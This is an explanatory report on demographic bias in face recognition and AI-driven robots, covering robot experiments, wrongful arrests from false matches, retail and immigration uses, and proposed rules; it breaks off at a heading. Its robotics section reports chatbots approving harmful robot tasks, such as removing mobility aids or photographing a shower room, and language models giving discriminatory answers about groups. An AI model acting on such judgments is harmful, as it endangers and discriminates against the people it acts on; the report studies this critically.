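Even the paper's description doesn't quite fit its table. Black men's scaled rate was 18 points higher for "criminal" than for "person", but 9 points higher than for the plain command "pack the block". The published p-value for "criminal" is 0.10, which is not significant. A caption describes these p-values as comparisons with "person", but they fit comparisons with "block". For instance, Black women scored 80.5 for "criminal", 80.4 for "block" and 68.8 for "person", so the p-value of 0.98 makes sense only as a comparison with "block".

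When given the "criminal" command, the arm packed Black men's blocks about 6% more often than white men's, with a margin of error of 18 points either way, so the experiment doesn't establish that the arm treated Black men as criminals more often than white men. It packed Black women's blocks less often than white men's for that command.

The press release makes the same mistake with "janitor". It says the robot identified Latino men as janitors 10% more often than white men, but the difference in the table is about 4%. The 10-point rise is again relative to Latino men's own rate for "person". The press release also says the robot identified women as homemakers "over white men", but no group of women had a higher placement rate than white men for that command.

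The "homemaker" result is nevertheless the clearest sign of a stereotype about Black women. Their scaled rate rose from 80 for "block" to 100 for "homemaker", a highly significant change. Latina women's rate also rose significantly, but white and Asian women's rates did not. A tester who checked only whether rates were equal would have judged "homemaker" the fairest of these commands for Black women.

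For "doctor", the arm packed blocks showing women of every group much less often than those showing white men. The rates for white and Asian women were significantly lower than for "block", while the rate for Black women fell only from 80 to 78. Black women's low rate for "doctor" therefore mostly reflects how seldom the arm packed their blocks in general.

### Did the arm fail to recognise Black women?

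Given the command "pack the person block", the arm left blocks showing Black women where they were in 33.5% of trials, compared with 18.3% for white men and 16.0% for Asian men. One possible explanation is that the robot did not recognise Black women as people, since CLIP had given non-human labels to Black people more often than to others in OpenAI's own test.

However, Black women's blocks already had the lowest scaled rate of any group of women with the plain "block" command, which describes nobody. Adding the word "person" lowered the rate by 12 points for Black women, 15 for Latina women and 17 each for white and Asian women. Black women's rate therefore remained the lowest, even though it fell the least.

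The researchers measured only where the blocks ended up. They did not try to identify anyone, or test whether the program could detect a Black woman's face, classify her as a woman, or match her to another photo of herself. In this experiment, the arm packed blocks with Black women's portraits less often than blocks with other people's, and the size of the gap depended on the words in the command.

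The effect of the words is good evidence that CLIP played a part, because the faces and the arm stayed the same while the words changed, and the words reach the program through CLIP. The gap with the plain command is harder to explain. CLIP might have caused it too, or the spatial network might give lower scores to blocks with certain colours or too little contrast. Dark skin alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Black men's blocks did almost as well as white men's with that command.

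Testing the same arm without CLIP would have helped to separate the two explanations. Hundt and colleagues did not do this, so they go too far when they call the evidence that CLIP encodes the injustice "definitive".

The gap could do harm whatever its cause. Hundt and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that handles boxes of hair products less reliably when the box shows a Black woman. Workers would have to move more of those boxes by hand, and the extra cost could make the products more expensive. The researchers also imagine a child asking a toy robot for the "doctor" doll. If the robot less often chose the doll that the child saw as a Black woman, it would be acting out a stereotype.

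Both examples go beyond what the study tested. It audited one program in simulation, using an idealised suction gripper and photographs instead of people. The database used broad American racial categories and gave people only the options "male" and "female". The results justify testing warehouse robots and toys, but they don't show how often those machines would fail.

### What counts as amplifying a stereotype

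When Hundt and colleagues say that the robot "amplifies" stereotypes, they are comparing it with a robot that does nothing. They define a malignant stereotype as any statistically significant difference in the robot's actions between groups, and say that the robot enacts and amplifies the stereotype if the difference would not exist had it done nothing. The standard measures of bias amplification instead compare a model's behaviour with its training data. Hundt and colleagues couldn't have done this for CLIP, because OpenAI has not released the training pictures.

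This definition suits a machine whose owner can leave it switched off. If a robot arm sorts people's pictures into "criminals" and others, it causes needless harm, even if a person would have sorted them more unfairly. The definition also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the robot.

But the definition doesn't distinguish a robot that exaggerates a stereotype from one that weakens it. Suppose human packers leave out Black women's products 20% more often than white men's, and a robot that replaces them does so 5% more often. The robot has reduced the gap, yet it still counts as amplifying the stereotype. A half-point gap also counts the same as a twelve-point gap, provided the researchers run enough trials. Doing nothing is also a poor standard for a rescue robot, since people may die if it stays still.

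The paper's other unusual measure is how often the robot refuses physiognomic instructions, which are commands to judge from appearance something a picture cannot show, such as criminality. The term comes from physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces. Hundt and colleagues count a trial as a successful refusal if the robot does not act on such a command. The CLIP-guided arm succeeded in 33% of trials, and an immobilised robot succeeds in 100%.

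The point of the comparison is fair, because an engineer who measures only completed tasks would count packing "the criminal" as a success. But the arm had no way to refuse a command, so when it left both blocks behind, it had presumably missed them or chosen a bad place to grasp. The 33% is therefore not evidence that it recognised an improper command.

The measure also treats too many commands as improper. Hundt and colleagues count a command as physiognomic if it describes the block at all. That includes "pack the blue block", which has a sensible answer if one portrait has a blue background, and "pack the person block", although both blocks visibly show people. A good robot would refuse to look for a criminal but would pack both blocks when asked for a person, and it would score worse for packing them.

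If each group appeared equally often, the arm packed an average of about 0.9 blocks per trial. It packed at least one block in 67% of trials, so it must have packed both in roughly 23%. Since the arm sometimes packed both blocks and sometimes neither, packing or passing over a Black woman's block did not necessarily mean doing the opposite with the other person's.

### Robots that plan with language models

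Robots can also use a language model, which works with text, to decide what to do. In a method called SayCan, the robot has a fixed list of possible actions, each with a short description. For each action, the program calculates:

score = P(description, given the instruction) × P(the robot can carry out the action)

The language model supplies the first probability, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues used this method in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025) to test how a description of a person changes the robot's choice of action. They set the second probability to 1, so only the language model's answer affected that choice.

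In one test, the robot had to choose whether to stand "close", at a "moderate" distance or "far" from someone. The researchers repeatedly gave the model the same sentence, changing only the description of the person, for example from "a German person" to "a blind person". Other tests covered how much to trust a co-worker, whether someone's office would be dirty and whom to rescue first.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. On average across the tasks, Mistral gave the harmful answer most often when a person was described as "Black". It rated only a Black person's room as more likely than not to be dirty, and it also rated Black people as a high security risk. GPT-3.5 gave few harmful answers for most groups, but it gave them with high confidence, mainly about disabled people and "Gypsy" people.

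Different words for the same group could produce different answers. When GPT-3.5 was asked which hotel guest to help, it favored "Black" guests over white ones but white guests over "African American" ones. A test that uses only one word for each group could therefore find a bias in either direction, depending on the word.

A robot can also harm a group by choosing its members more often for chores. GPT-3.5 preferred women to men for doing laundry by an average of 42 percentage points, and other ethnic groups to white people for cooking dinner by 38. These averages don't show how often it would choose Black women. Azeem and colleagues also tested combinations of traits, but most of the examples they discuss are men. For instance, Mistral gave a Black autistic man about a 50% chance of having a dirty room, and a white autistic man about 20%.

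The discrimination tests used only sentences, with no camera or robot, and the instructions included a person's race or disability. Developers can leave out such details for many tasks. For example, a cleaning robot can inspect a floor without information about the owner's race. These details are harder to exclude if a camera sends the model pictures of people or the robot stores what they say about themselves.

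Azeem and colleagues also gave four chatbots available in December 2023 a list of 31 harmful tasks and asked whether a robot could do each one and whether it was acceptable. Microsoft's Copilot rated one task as acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids without permission. Another task, sending criminals to a separate line at the entrance to a secure building, relied on physiognomy, the practice of judging character from appearance. ChatGPT, Gemini and HuggingChat rated it feasible.

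The researchers judged a chatbot unsafe for general use on a robot if it failed even once, and all four did. This is a reasonable standard for poisoning or theft, where one failure may be enough to injure someone. It is little help in telling which chatbot is safer, though, and a developer choosing among them would care whether a chatbot failed once or ten times. The chatbots are also three years old, so their scores don't describe the models of late 2026.

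### Tests of pedestrian detectors

A self-driving car is a robot that can kill a person it fails to detect. Its pedestrian detector works much like a face detector. Missing a person in one frame may not cause a crash, because the camera takes many pictures a second, but repeated misses leave the car less time to brake.

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether detectors do worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Hundt and colleagues cite *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, a 2019 study by Benjamin Wilson and colleagues, which found that they do. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four collections of street pictures and found that they detected light-skinned and dark-skinned people about equally well overall. The detectors were significantly worse at detecting children than adults, and at night they also differed significantly in how well they detected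 women and men.

Both results could be right, since the studies tested different detectors and pictures. The later study covers more detectors, so it is better evidence against a general claim that self-driving cars fail to detect dark-skinned people. It can't rule out a problem limited to a particular detector or to certain conditions.

A system could also miss dark-skinned women at a high rate even if its average miss rates are equal across skin tones. Because results for women and men differ at night, testers should report night-time results for dark-skinned women separately.

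Other factors may matter more than skin tone when a system detects pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines how pedestrians' poses and objects that partly hide their bodies affect the fairness of detection. If more of the pictures of one group show people partly hidden behind parked cars, a detector may miss that group more often for reasons unrelated to skin tone.

### Vision-language-action robots

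CLIPort belongs to an early generation of robots that follow typed commands. *RoboView-Bias* (2025), which presents a test of visual bias in robots that handle objects, describes two newer designs. One is the vision-language-action model, a single network that turns pictures and words directly into movements. In the other, a vision-language model makes the plan and a separate program moves the robot. Both designs use a vision-language model to interpret the camera's images, so both could inherit its biases.

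Direct evidence on how these robots treat different people is scarce. *QuoVLA* (2026) reports experiments on simulated and tabletop tasks with no human subjects, and calls for further safety checks before practical use. The ethics statement in *From Spatial to Actions* (2025), another paper on a vision-language-action model, says only that any AI system may show bias. Nobody seems to have run a version of the block experiment on a vision-language-action robot and published separate results for Black women.

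*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) tested a robot that uses a vision-language model to choose a route. The robot had to choose which member of a human resources department to deliver a document to. A program drew several possible routes on a map, and one of three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or o1) chose between them. Over 100 runs, the models consistently sent the robot to the same employee, Mary, even when the type of document changed.

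The researchers regard this as unfair because Mary would get all the work. They suggest that the models associated her age, gender and cultural background with more experience. That is possible, but the models might instead have favoured her route or her place on the list. Swapping the employees' descriptions while keeping the routes the same would be a better test.

Vision-language models also show social bias when they aren't controlling a robot. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) tested four leading models of the time for gender and racial bias, using multiple-choice questions about pictures of people, and none was consistently fair. Partly removing biased signals from the models' internal calculations made their answers fairer. A robot would still need its own test, because fairer answers about pictures don't guarantee fairer movements.

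### Teaching a robot to refuse

Hundt and colleagues propose that a robot told to pack "the criminal" should make an emergency stop and refer the user to a lesson on physiognomy. Once the user had completed the lesson, the robot would resume work, but only on other kinds of task. They apply the same rule to positive labels, because a portrait doesn't show who is a doctor or a good person.

A robot can refuse such a command only if it can tell that the picture lacks the necessary information, which depends on both the command and the picture. "Pass me the doctor doll" makes the robot guess from appearance if both dolls wear ordinary clothes, but not if one has "doctor" printed on its box. A list of forbidden words that included "doctor" would block the request in both cases, and would miss a harmful request worded differently.

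In the chatbot tests, all four chatbots rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Azeem and colleagues found that asking about acceptability as well as difficulty cut wrong decisions of both kinds, from roughly a fifth of tasks to an eighth. A robot's developer could easily add that question. But each chatbot answered only once under each condition, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The remaining errors are also far too common for a machine that can injure people.

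Refusal also solves only part of the original problem. A robot that never looks for criminals could still pack blocks showing Black women less often when someone asks it to "pack the block". Fixing that requires more equal performance on legitimate commands. Hundt and colleagues argue that equal performance is not enough either, because a robot that picks out "criminals" of every race at the same rate is still acting on pseudoscience.

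### Testing before physical trials

Robot developers usually test in simulation first, because a simulated arm can't hurt anyone or break anything. Hundt and colleagues argue that developers should test for discrimination in the same order. If a robot treats groups unequally in simulation, developers should assume that a physical one would too, and should not build or run it until they have found and corrected the cause. For this reason, the researchers did not repeat their experiment on a physical arm.

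The assumption may sometimes be wrong, since a real camera and gripper could make the gap larger or smaller. But a false assurance could harm the people around the robot, which is worse than losing some engineering time to a false alarm in simulation. A robot that passes the simulation could still be unsafe, so each later stage would need its own tests. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model. Every layer of protection has holes, so they stack several and try to keep the holes from lining up.

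The number of possible commands is a harder problem. Hundt and colleagues tested 62 commands, but a robot that accepts ordinary language could receive any sentence, and no developer can test them all. The researchers therefore recommend limiting what a robot accepts to a range that an audit can cover. For example, a warehouse robot that finds boxes by barcode doesn't have to interpret the face on the packaging. It is less flexible, but its developer can test it far more thoroughly.

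OpenAI gave similar advice about CLIP. The model's documentation put every deployed use out of scope and called for testing with a fixed set of categories. Hundt and colleagues found several robotics papers that used CLIP anyway, and only the CLIPort paper mentioned the advice. CLIPort's conference reviews are public, and no reviewer raised the risk of stereotypes.

### Pausing or ending a project

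If a robot fails these tests, Hundt and colleagues recommend pausing the project, reworking it or winding it down. A pause gives developers time to find the cause, and any new version has to repeat all the tests. Ending the project makes sense when the task itself is flawed, such as judging criminality from faces. A more accurate model wouldn't help, because a picture of a face doesn't show whether the person is a criminal.

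Someone needs the authority to stop the work. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that developers often consider fairness important but someone else's job. Model makers and robot builders each expect the other to check the model. Reviewers could require evidence of testing before they accept a paper, and companies could give a safety team the power to halt a product, even where the law doesn't require it. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the language-model study calls for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

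A certifier would need a clearer standard than the one in the block experiment. With enough trials, almost any robot will show some statistically significant difference between groups, so a rule against every such difference would stop nearly every project. A limit on the size of the gap would be more practical, and it should depend on what the robot does. A half-point gap matters more in detecting pedestrians, where it could kill people, than in packing boxes, where it may lose someone a little money.

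## How a wrong match becomes an arrest or an expulsion

A false match causes harm only when someone acts on it. In a police investigation, a reviewer, a witness, a prosecutor and a magistrate may each have a chance to stop the mistake. In 2023 all four missed a false match that led Detroit police to arrest Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, ended her lawsuit and records what happened at each step.

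### From a petrol station camera to a cell

On 29 January 2023 a man told police that he had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know. After he dropped her off, she went to another car, and a man got out of it and took the victim's car at gunpoint. The next day a woman returned the victim's stolen phone to a petrol station, where a security camera filmed her. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer on the case, took stills from the video and asked the department's intelligence unit to run a face search.

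The search picture had low resolution, and the woman in it was looking to the side and wearing a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline, according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supported Woodruff. Such defects lower the right person's score, so strangers are more likely to outrank her. The Federation of American Scientists describes another case, in which a surveillance picture was too poor to produce any results. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photo of Harrelson instead.

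The Detroit search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff as the lead, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The court had no evidence of how he ruled out the other 72. The gallery consisted of arrest photos, and nobody knew whether it included the real suspect. If it didn't, the investigator should have chosen none of the candidates.

Police got other leads the same day. The victim said the woman was called "Trinidad". Officers found the stolen car and arrested the driver, who looked at a picture of the woman, gave the same name and said they were friends on Facebook. The ruling mentions no attempt to trace her that way. Instead, a detective prepared a line-up of six photos that included a 2015 mugshot of Woodruff, and the victim picked her. The victim had said that he drank with the woman, passed out and might have been drugged, which makes his memory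 of her face less reliable.

Oliver then requested an arrest warrant. A police captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it, but all three relied on Oliver's written account. Oliver had read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on her upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video but left this difference out of the request.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. As soon as Oliver saw her in custody, she realised that Woodruff was too heavily pregnant to be the woman in the video. Oliver's superior told her to question Woodruff anyway, nobody at the prosecutor's office answered her calls, and a magistrate said that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).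 She had contractions there and went to hospital after her release. The charges remained in place for another 19 days.

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. A signed warrant normally protects an officer from a claim of false arrest, unless the officer lied or was reckless about the truth on a point that mattered. Judge Judith Levy found no evidence that Oliver had done either. She thought Oliver might have been negligent in leaving out the tattoo, but not dishonest. She also held that Oliver's failure to investigate further did not invalidate the warrant.

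The ruling doesn't settle whether a face search followed by a line-up is enough to justify an arrest. The ACLU argued that it is not, but Woodruff's side declined to adopt that argument, so Levy could not rule on it. She added that Oliver would probably have been immune anyway, because no court had previously warned officers against relying on such evidence.

### Why a line-up is weak confirmation

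A face search finds the people in its gallery who look most like the person in the picture. If the culprit is in the gallery and the picture is good, she will probably come first. If she isn't in the gallery, the top results will be the people who look most like her.

The Michigan database held more than five million arrest photos. If one person in a million looked enough like the suspect to fool a witness, a gallery of five million people would contain about five such lookalikes. A detective following up a tip or a fingerprint would hardly ever come across one by chance, but a face search is designed to put them at the top of the list.

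The witness at a line-up then makes the same judgment as the software, which is whether two faces look alike. The other people in the line-up, called fillers, rarely resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, because an officer picks them by hand, while the software finds the suspect by searching millions of faces. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert on eyewitnesses quoted by the ACLU, made this point about an earlier Detroit case and noted that a witness is more likely to choose the wrong person when the fillers look little like the culprit.

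A hypothetical example shows how much weaker a line-up becomes as evidence when innocent suspects look like the culprit. Suppose half of all leads are right, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, 100 line-ups produce 30 correct picks and 5 wrong ones, so 86% of the suspects picked are guilty. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 40% of the time, there are 20 wrong picks, and only 60% of the suspects picked are guilty. The witness may sound equally sure in both cases, but the second line-up adds little to the 50% chance the police started with.

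Detroit's police leaders blamed the handling of the line-up and defended the software, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The line-up did fail, but Woodruff would still have looked like the suspect if police had handled it better. Detectives could use other candidates from the same search as fillers so that everyone in the line-up looked similar, but then one of the fillers might be the culprit. Detroit has since banned arrests based only on a face search and a line-up.

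### Four more wrongful arrests

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after a false facial recognition match. No eyewitness was available, so police showed the surveillance video to an employee of the store's insurance company, who then picked Williams from a set of photos. She had seen the thief only in that video, the same poor footage that had produced the false match. Police also failed to look into Williams's alibi, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

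In Christopher Gatlin's case, the witness was the victim, a security guard who had been brutally assaulted. The software had suggested Gatlin as a match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police steered the guard towards choosing Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face match, even though their own rules treat a match only as a lead. The victim picked him from a line-up, but police could have checked her first description in minutes and seen that he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she described.

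The fourth case involved a white grandmother from Tennessee. Police arrested her while she was babysitting four children and accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills and lost her home. Her case shows that white people can still be wrongly arrested when investigators don't check a match, even though error rates are lower for them.

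According to the ACLU, Woodruff was the sixth person and the first woman to report such a false accusation when she sued in 2023, and all six were Black. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people.

The true number is probably higher, because people who don't know about a search cannot report a false match. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* review of records from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states, which found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about the searches. The count also cannot be turned into an error rate. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years of using them, but there is no figure for how many of those people were innocent.

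Five of the first six people were men, probably because police search mostly for men. But tests often find more false positives for Black women than for Black men, so each search for a Black woman may carry a higher risk of a wrong match.

### Can people catch the software's mistakes?

Police often say that a trained person checks every match. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2021, cited by the ACLU, David White and colleagues reported that people make errors 50% of the time, on average, when deciding which faces in a candidate list match the search image. Random guessing would be wrong more often, because a list offers many possible answers, but human review is still far too unreliable to be the main protection against a wrongful arrest.

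Pictures that are difficult for software also tend to be difficult for people. When a face is blurred or a stranger is a close lookalike, the reviewer sees the same poor evidence the program used, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that people miss many of the program's errors. Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each accepted a wrong candidate 20% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept her in fewer than 1% of cases. But the figure could be close to 20% if they all found the same resemblance convincing.

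People are worse at recognising faces of other races than faces of their own, a pattern psychologists call the other-race effect. One proposed reason is that most people see more faces of their own race, much as a network may learn from an unbalanced set of photos. White reviewers may therefore be least accurate on Black women's faces, for which several matchers also produce the most false positives.

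Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for information that might contradict it. Police can make it worse by the way they pass on results. The investigator in Detroit received one name without the other 72 candidates, some of whom might have looked just as much like the suspect. Seeing several side by side would have made the choice look less certain. But we can't tell from wrongful arrests how much the computer adds to the problem, because police also ignored alibis and steered witnesses before they had face recognition.

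Adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists cites research that found current systems recognised faces better than a typical person, and that combining a system's results with a less accurate person's judgement sometimes gave worse results than the system alone. Suppose a program correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 pairs of photos as showing the same person or different people. A reviewer corrects half of its 50 mistakes but also overrules it on 10% of the pairs it got right. This fixes 25 answers but spoils 95, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88%.

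That doesn't mean police would arrest fewer innocent people if they removed the reviewer. Accuracy counts a missed culprit and a false accusation equally. A reviewer who can only reject matches may reject many correct ones, but she can't create a false one. The investigator in Woodruff's case could, because he chose a suspect from 73 possibilities the software gave him.

### Would a simple rule prevent most of the harm?

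A commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists argues that it is "stunningly easy" to write rules that remove most of the risk of discrimination. The commentator says that requiring extra confirmation before anyone relies on a match would probably be enough, and that researchers who find bias in software too rarely ask whether such a rule could control it.

The cases above support much of this argument. A visit to Woodruff's home would have shown that she was pregnant, and a check of the Tennessee woman's movements might have kept her out of jail. Neither check depends on anyone's ability to compare faces. A rule requiring such evidence would protect people even from very inaccurate software, and police could adopt it long before engineers close the error gaps.

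However, the extra evidence has to be independent of the face match. A second reviewer or a line-up, both used in Woodruff's case, only adds another opinion about the same resemblance. Phone records, fingerprints or proof of where she was would have properly tested the match. Officers also have to follow the rule. The New York policy did not prevent Trevis Williams's arrest, and Oliver and the city of Detroit both accepted in court that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest.

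A good rule, if enforced, would therefore probably prevent most wrongful arrests of this kind. It would do less to prevent harm before an arrest. If searches are more likely to return Black women wrongly, police looking for confirmation will still question them, their relatives or their employers more often.

### What the British inspectorate found

In November 2026 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported on how forces use retrospective searches, which use pictures from past events rather than from live cameras. The Home Office had requested this inspection when it published the Police National Database test.

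Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on *The Guardian*'s coverage, quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

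These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that trained staff check every match. A trained operator may understand that a match is only a lead, but that helps little if the investigator who receives it does not. The scale of the problem is unclear from the phrase "a small number of cases", and the findings do not give the number of wrongful arrests or separate results for Black women.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, adds that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a defence lawyer may be unable to find out why police first became interested in the suspect. The post also cites inspectorate figures showing that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

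That percentage may be a poor measure of how often searches succeed. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that 57 of the 3,813 searches of the Police National Database by Scotland's police in 2023–24, or 1.5%, produced a match or lead. The figures may differ because the 74% includes every search in which the software returned a face, while the Scottish figure includes only those that a person considered useful. Poor Scottish custody photos could also explain part of the difference. If most of the software's suggestions go no further, reviewers must be rejecting wrong candidates very often, and even a low rate of reviewer mistakes could affect many people.

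Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a usable image. The two positions are compatible, since a search can help solve a case that police would otherwise abandon. But more searches will produce more false matches unless the threshold, the pictures or the checks improve.

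### How arrests fill the gallery

Woodruff was in the Michigan gallery, and so at risk of a false match, because police had photographed her after an earlier arrest. Women in a group that police arrest more often therefore face a higher risk, even if the software has the same false match rate for every group. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100,000 women each break the law equally often, but police arrest and photograph 4,000 women from the first and 2,000 from the second. If the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of photos of different women within each group, a search for a woman who isn't in the gallery has about a 4% chance of a false match in the first group and 2% in the second.

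Correct matches can widen the difference too. A search can only find women whose photos are already in the gallery, so police will more easily identify offenders from the group with more photos there. Those arrests make the group look more criminal in police statistics, which may attract more patrols, more arrests and more photographs. Wrongful arrests also add photos, but probably too few to cause much of this cycle, which comes mostly from ordinary arrests that were already unequal.

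Deleting photographs weakens the loop. Police in Scotland delete images of people who were arrested but not convicted, unless they have earlier convictions. The Scottish commissioner found that the UK database nevertheless contains many images of innocent people from England and Wales, including children, victims and witnesses. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that police search the custody photos of large numbers of people who were never charged. The inspectorate also found that forces had kept custody photos they should have deleted.

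Police could instead search driving licence photos, which cover most adults and not only the people officers chose to arrest. That would reduce the racial imbalance, but it would expose millions more people to false matches, and the larger gallery would make such matches more common.

### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

Shops can act on a match without a line-up or a warrant. From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to compare customers with pictures of people it suspected of repeated shoplifting. The system alerted staff when it found a match. Employees in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers, told them to leave, or called the police. In one case, they searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

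The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, investigated. The Federation of American Scientists' account of its complaint describes failures at every stage:

- **Before launch:** Rite Aid did not consider the foreseeable harm to customers or test the system's accuracy.
- **In the gallery:** It did not enforce standards for picture quality. A blurred picture of a suspect can match a similarly blurred picture of someone else.
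- **In the stores:** It did not properly train or supervise the employees who received alerts, or warn them that a match could be wrong.
- **Afterwards:** It did not monitor accuracy or keep track of false alerts and how employees responded to them.

The last failure helps explain how the system could run for eight years. A false match that leads to an arrest may eventually reach a court, but when a customer leaves a shop in embarrassment, there is no record unless the company makes one.

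Rite Aid had placed the system mainly in areas with a disproportionate number of non-white residents. The FTC also found higher rates of false positives in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Uneven placement and higher error rates multiply each other's effects, and an unbalanced gallery multiplies them further. In an invented example, a chain receives 100,000 visits a month from Black women and 100,000 from white women, and the software mistakes people only for others in the same group.

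| | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to stores with the system | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Women from the same group in the gallery | 600 | 300 |
| False positives per million comparisons | 5 | 1 |
| Expected false alerts | 180 | 6 |

Black women are three times as likely as white women to enter a store with the system, they have twice as many possible lookalikes in its gallery, and each comparison is five times as likely to be wrong. Together, these differences make false alerts 30 times as common for Black women. If the company bought software with an error rate of one in a million for both groups, Black women would still receive 36 false alerts and white women 6. A test of the software alone would then show no bias, although most of the people wrongly accused would still be Black.

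The FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition in its stores. It acted under ordinary consumer law, which shows that a regulator can act without a special law on face recognition. But the ban came only after years of false accusations, and it applies to one company. Other retailers, such as the supermarket chain Wegmans, still use the technology to look for people accused of shoplifting.

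A confirmation rule is also harder to apply in a shop. An employee has a few minutes at most and usually no evidence except the customer's face and the picture in the alert. The safest rule might be that staff can offer help or watch the shelves, but can't search or expel anyone because of a match. That would make the system less useful against theft, and staff would still watch some innocent customers more closely than others.

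### Face scans by US immigration agents

Immigration agents in the United States can now use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph someone on the street and search several government databases for her face. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for migrants, describes the app's use in Minnesota early in 2026, during a campaign that the city of Minneapolis estimated led to about 4,000 arrests. Agents also collected information about US citizens, because they do not know someone's immigration status when they first stop her.

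Gurmu and colleagues argue that agents are more likely to stop and scan Black migrants, and that the app is more likely to misidentify them. As with Rite Aid's choice of stores, more scans lead to more false matches. If agents scan one group three times as often as another, that group will have three times as many false matches even at an equal error rate.

Their evidence for the second risk is weaker. They cite Gender Shades for the claim that face recognition has been less accurate on darker skin, but that study did not test face matching. NIST's tests are more relevant, but they do not measure this app's error rate as agents use it. A photo of a person standing in front of an agent is probably better than a still from a petrol station camera, which should make wrong matches less likely. Searching several large databases makes them more likely.

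Agents may also have less time to check a match. The Detroit police had two weeks between the search and the arrest to discover that Woodruff was pregnant, while an agent on the street can detain someone within minutes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a false match could lead immigration authorities to detain or even deport a US citizen. It is not known how often Mobile Fortify has returned the wrong person, or how many of those people were Black women.

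## Proposed rules: audits, limits and bans

Rules on facial recognition can apply before a company sells the software or while someone uses it, and some ban its use. Most existing rules concern police searches. They don't protect a woman whom a photo app labels as an animal, and only a few require anyone to measure error gaps.

### Testing before sale

NIST runs the most thorough tests of face matching, but companies don't have to take part. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments use their buying power, since police forces are public customers. A force could refuse to buy any product unless the maker had published the product's error rates by demographic group.

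Two US states have passed laws with similar requirements. Washington's 2020 law requires public agencies to choose suppliers that allow independent tests of their software for unfair differences between groups, and that plan a remedy if the tests find a serious difference. Virginia's 2022 law lets police use only software that found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, with little variation in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.

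The 98% standard measures missed matches, but preventing false accusations requires measuring false matches. The Cognitec software in Britain's Police National Database would easily pass a test for missed matches, despite its many false matches for Black women.

Neither state explicitly requires separate results for combined groups such as Black women. In the British test, reporting results by race alone would have nearly halved the apparent risk to Black women. It is not known whether either law has narrowed any gap between groups.

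The Federation also proposes that companies describe their training data. Publishing the photos could violate the privacy of the people in them, but a company could state how many people from each group are in the data and what it did to balance the groups. A buyer could treat a collection with hardly any Black women as a warning, but a balanced collection would be much weaker evidence that the product is fair, because networks trained on equal numbers from each group have still performed much better on some groups than on others.

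### What an auditor needs

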